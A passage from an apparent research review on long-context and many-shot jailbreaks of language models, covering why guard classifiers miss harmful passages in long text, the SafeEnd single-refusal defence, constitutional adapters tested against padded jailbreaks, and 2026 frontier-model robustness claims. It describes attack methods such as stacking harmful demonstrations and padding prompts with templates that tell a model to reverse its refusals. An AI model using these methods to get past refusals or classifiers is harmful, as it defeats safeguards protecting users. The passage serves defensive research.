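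So weaker attention causes some of the loss, but the boost recovered only a small part of it. Hiding everything except the passage raised detection from 47.8% to 70.2%, more than three times the gain from the largest boost. Boosting more heads might have recovered more.

The researchers also hid the passage and left an equal amount of harmless text visible. The guards still flagged 24.0% of the texts, so some of the 47.8% were probably correct by coincidence rather than because the guards detected the harmful passage.

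### What applies to chat models

Missing a harmful passage is a different failure from agreeing to a harmful request. A classifier has to find the passage wherever it occurs, whereas a chat model normally receives the request at the end of the prompt. Even for harmful passages at the very end of a user prompt, detection dropped suddenly, from 55.49% at 16,384 words to 31.27% at 32,768.

The attention results are the most likely to carry over to general models, because developers make guards by training those models further. Chen and colleagues compared the six guards with the models they came from, including Llama-3.1-8B, which Kim and colleagues tested, as did Dai and Patel. Mostly the same heads attended to the harmful passage before and after guard training. At 32,768 words, the guards' most selective heads gave the passage 1.8 to 5.3 times as much attention as the original models' most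 selective heads did.

A chat model may therefore miss a harmful passage in harmless text at least as easily as a guard. This could help explain why essays and benign demonstrations sometimes weakened refusals more than harmful demonstrations of the same length did. But the researchers did not measure refusals. Dai and Patel also found that benign demonstrations lowered compliance in two models.

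### One refusal at the end of the prompt

*Mitigating Many-shot Jailbreak Attacks with One Single Demonstration* tests SafeEnd, a defence that adds one short exchange after the real question. In the exchange, a user asks how to get around security checks and the assistant declines. The next table shows how well attacks with 32 to 256 harmful demonstrations worked with and without SafeEnd.

| Model | Without SafeEnd | Highest rate with SafeEnd |
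|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | Peak of 63.5% at 64 demonstrations | About 4.2% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | Rises from 22.0% to 39.5% | About 3.5% |
| DeepSeek-V3 | Rises to 12.1% at 256 | About 2.5% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | Rises to 10.7% at 256 | About 2.1% |

(The paper is inconsistent about the undefended rates. Its main table gives 39.5% for Qwen with 32 demonstrations, where the discussion of longer attacks gives 22.0%.)

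The position of the refusal made an enormous difference. These are the success rates for Llama-3.1-8B with 32 harmful demonstrations, on questions from two benchmarks:

| Position of the refusal | HarmBench | AdvBench |
|---|---|---|
| No refusal | 63.5% | 74.8% |
| Start of the prompt | 58.0% | 69.0% |
| Middle of the demonstrations | 42.5% | 51.2% |
| After the real question | 4.2% | 4.5% |

On HarmBench, placing the refusal at the start of the prompt divided the odds of a successful attack by about 1.3, while placing it at the end divided them by about 40. The simplest versions of both explanations can't account for this difference, because neither gives position any role. The result is consistent with in-context learning that gives extra weight to recent examples, as in Dai and Patel's tests of order. It is also consistent with a version of signal dilution in which a refusal signal weakens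 with distance, because a refusal at the end is closest to the answer.

The researchers favour a learning explanation, in which harmful demonstrations act like a temporary round of harmful training and one refusal can reverse it because safety training has made the model especially responsive to refusals. But this would not explain why the same refusal barely works at the start. They also say the added refusal shifts the model's representation of the harmful question. In models such as Llama and Qwen, each token attends only to earlier ones, so text placed after the question can't change how the model represents the question and can only affect what it computes afterwards.

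Their measurements of the model's internal state also leave the question open. They placed 1 to 16 harmful demonstrations before the same harmful questions and recorded the state at the end of each question. As the number of demonstrations grew, the state moved steadily from a region typical of harmful requests to one typical of harmless requests. Learning from the demonstrations could cause this, but so could a refusal signal that fades as the context gets longer. Repeating the measurement with filler of the same length would help distinguish these explanations.

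The results on harmless questions count against a simpler explanation, that SafeEnd makes the model lose track of the real question because another exchange now follows it. Llama's score on a set of school mathematics problems fell from 78.1% to 77.8%, and its refusals of harmless questions that sound unsafe rose from 9.0% to 9.2%, so the added refusal affected harmful requests selectively. The researchers did not try a harmless exchange in the same position, which would have shown whether the refusal itself was necessary.

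SafeEnd's success therefore doesn't clearly favour either explanation, but the length of the attacks provides some evidence. The paper reports average prompt lengths of about 1,600 to 5,300 tokens across a range of models, including 2,649 for GPT-4o. If the 32-demonstration prompts for Llama-3.1-8B were about as short, their length could have done little to weaken refusals, and the undefended success rate of 63.5% would owe much more to the demonstrations' content.

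The researchers used Llama Guard 3 as the judge, which adds some uncertainty. In Chen and colleagues' tests, the 8-billion-parameter version missed most harmful passages in long texts. If the researchers gave the judge the whole prompt as well as the answer, it could have missed successful attacks, especially in the longest prompts.

### Defences that do not depend on distance

In September 2026, *Constitutional adapters* compared defences written into the prompt with defences that act inside the model. An adapter is a small set of extra parameters that changes the model's computation at every token. The researchers trained one set of adapters on stories and advice based on Anthropic's written principles for its Claude models, and another on similar text without ethical content. They subtracted the second set from the first to keep the effect of the principles and remove that of the writing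 style.

To test the defences at different lengths, they inserted up to 65,536 tokens from a 1908 book about horses between the system prompt (the developer's instructions at the start) and a jailbreak. The jailbreak used fixed templates that tell the model to reverse its refusals, and it included no harmful demonstrations. The main model was Qwen3.5-4B.

Without padding, system prompts about safety worked well. One that summarised Anthropic's principles lowered the attack's success rate by 43 points. As the padding grew, the system prompts became less effective, and eventually the model did worse with them than without. The adapters remained effective throughout, as did a simpler method that adds a fixed "refusal direction" to the model's internal activity at every token.

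The researchers suggest that system prompts fail because the model pays less attention to them as the distance grows. That would be a form of signal dilution, but the diluted signal would be an instruction in the prompt, not the refusal training in the weights. The model without any added defence gives a better test of refusal training:

| Padding (tokens) | 0 | 8,192 | 16,384 | 32,768 | 65,536 |
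|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Attack success, no added defence | 55.2% | 47.5% | 49.4% | 54.1% | 64.1% |

This rate fell at first and did not pass its starting point until the longest padding, whereas it should have risen throughout if longer text steadily weakened refusal training. With 259 harmful requests, the standard error of a difference between two of these rates is about four points if each request counts once, so the final rise of nine points above the starting rate is about two standard errors. This is weak evidence that very long padding erodes refusal training, and there is no sign of erosion at 32,768 tokens or fewer.

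Fading attention can't fully explain the failure of the system prompts either. If the model had merely stopped attending to them, its results should have matched those of the undefended model, not fallen below them. The researchers did not measure attention, and the simple attention formula is a poor guide to this model because only 8 of its 32 layers use ordinary attention. The others use a variant that doesn't divide a fixed amount of attention among all the tokens in the same way. A useful further test would put the same safety instructions after the padding. If they worked again, the problem would be distance rather than total length.

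The adapters' success gives little evidence of what weakened refusal. They push the model toward safer behaviour at every token, including the ones it generates, so they should help whether the cause was length, distance or the jailbreak itself. They also made the model refuse more harmless requests. Their success shows, however, that a small model can still refuse after 65,536 tokens of padding.

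The researchers left three other jailbreaks out of the padding test because, according to the paper's appendix, padding had large effects on them even without any defence. They don't give the figures or say whether the attacks became more or less successful. If padding made all three more successful, that would be better evidence for an effect of length than anything in the published padding results.

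### Frontier models in 2026

The models in these defence studies are small or no longer current. Developers' reports on the newest models give some evidence about jailbreaks in general. In its system card for GPT-6 Astra, the flagship model it released in September 2026, OpenAI describes the model as much more robust to jailbreaks than GPT-5.6 Sol, "including across longer trajectories". A longer trajectory could mean more tokens, more turns of conversation or more steps by an agent, so the claim doesn't isolate the effect of any one of them.

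In *Path to Astra*, OpenAI reports that Astra refused 91.5% of requests in its tests of jailbreaks for cyberattacks, compared with 59% for GPT-5.6 Sol. OpenAI credits the improvement to new training techniques. But a single rate across all the jailbreaks can't show how refusals change with the number of harmful demonstrations or the length of the prompt.

OpenAI also runs classifiers alongside the model, including some that read its internal activity. An attack on the deployed system has to get past both the model's refusal training and the classifiers, and a long prompt could affect the two differently. Chen and colleagues tested only guards that read text, but their results are a reason to test such classifiers on long prompts separately from the model.
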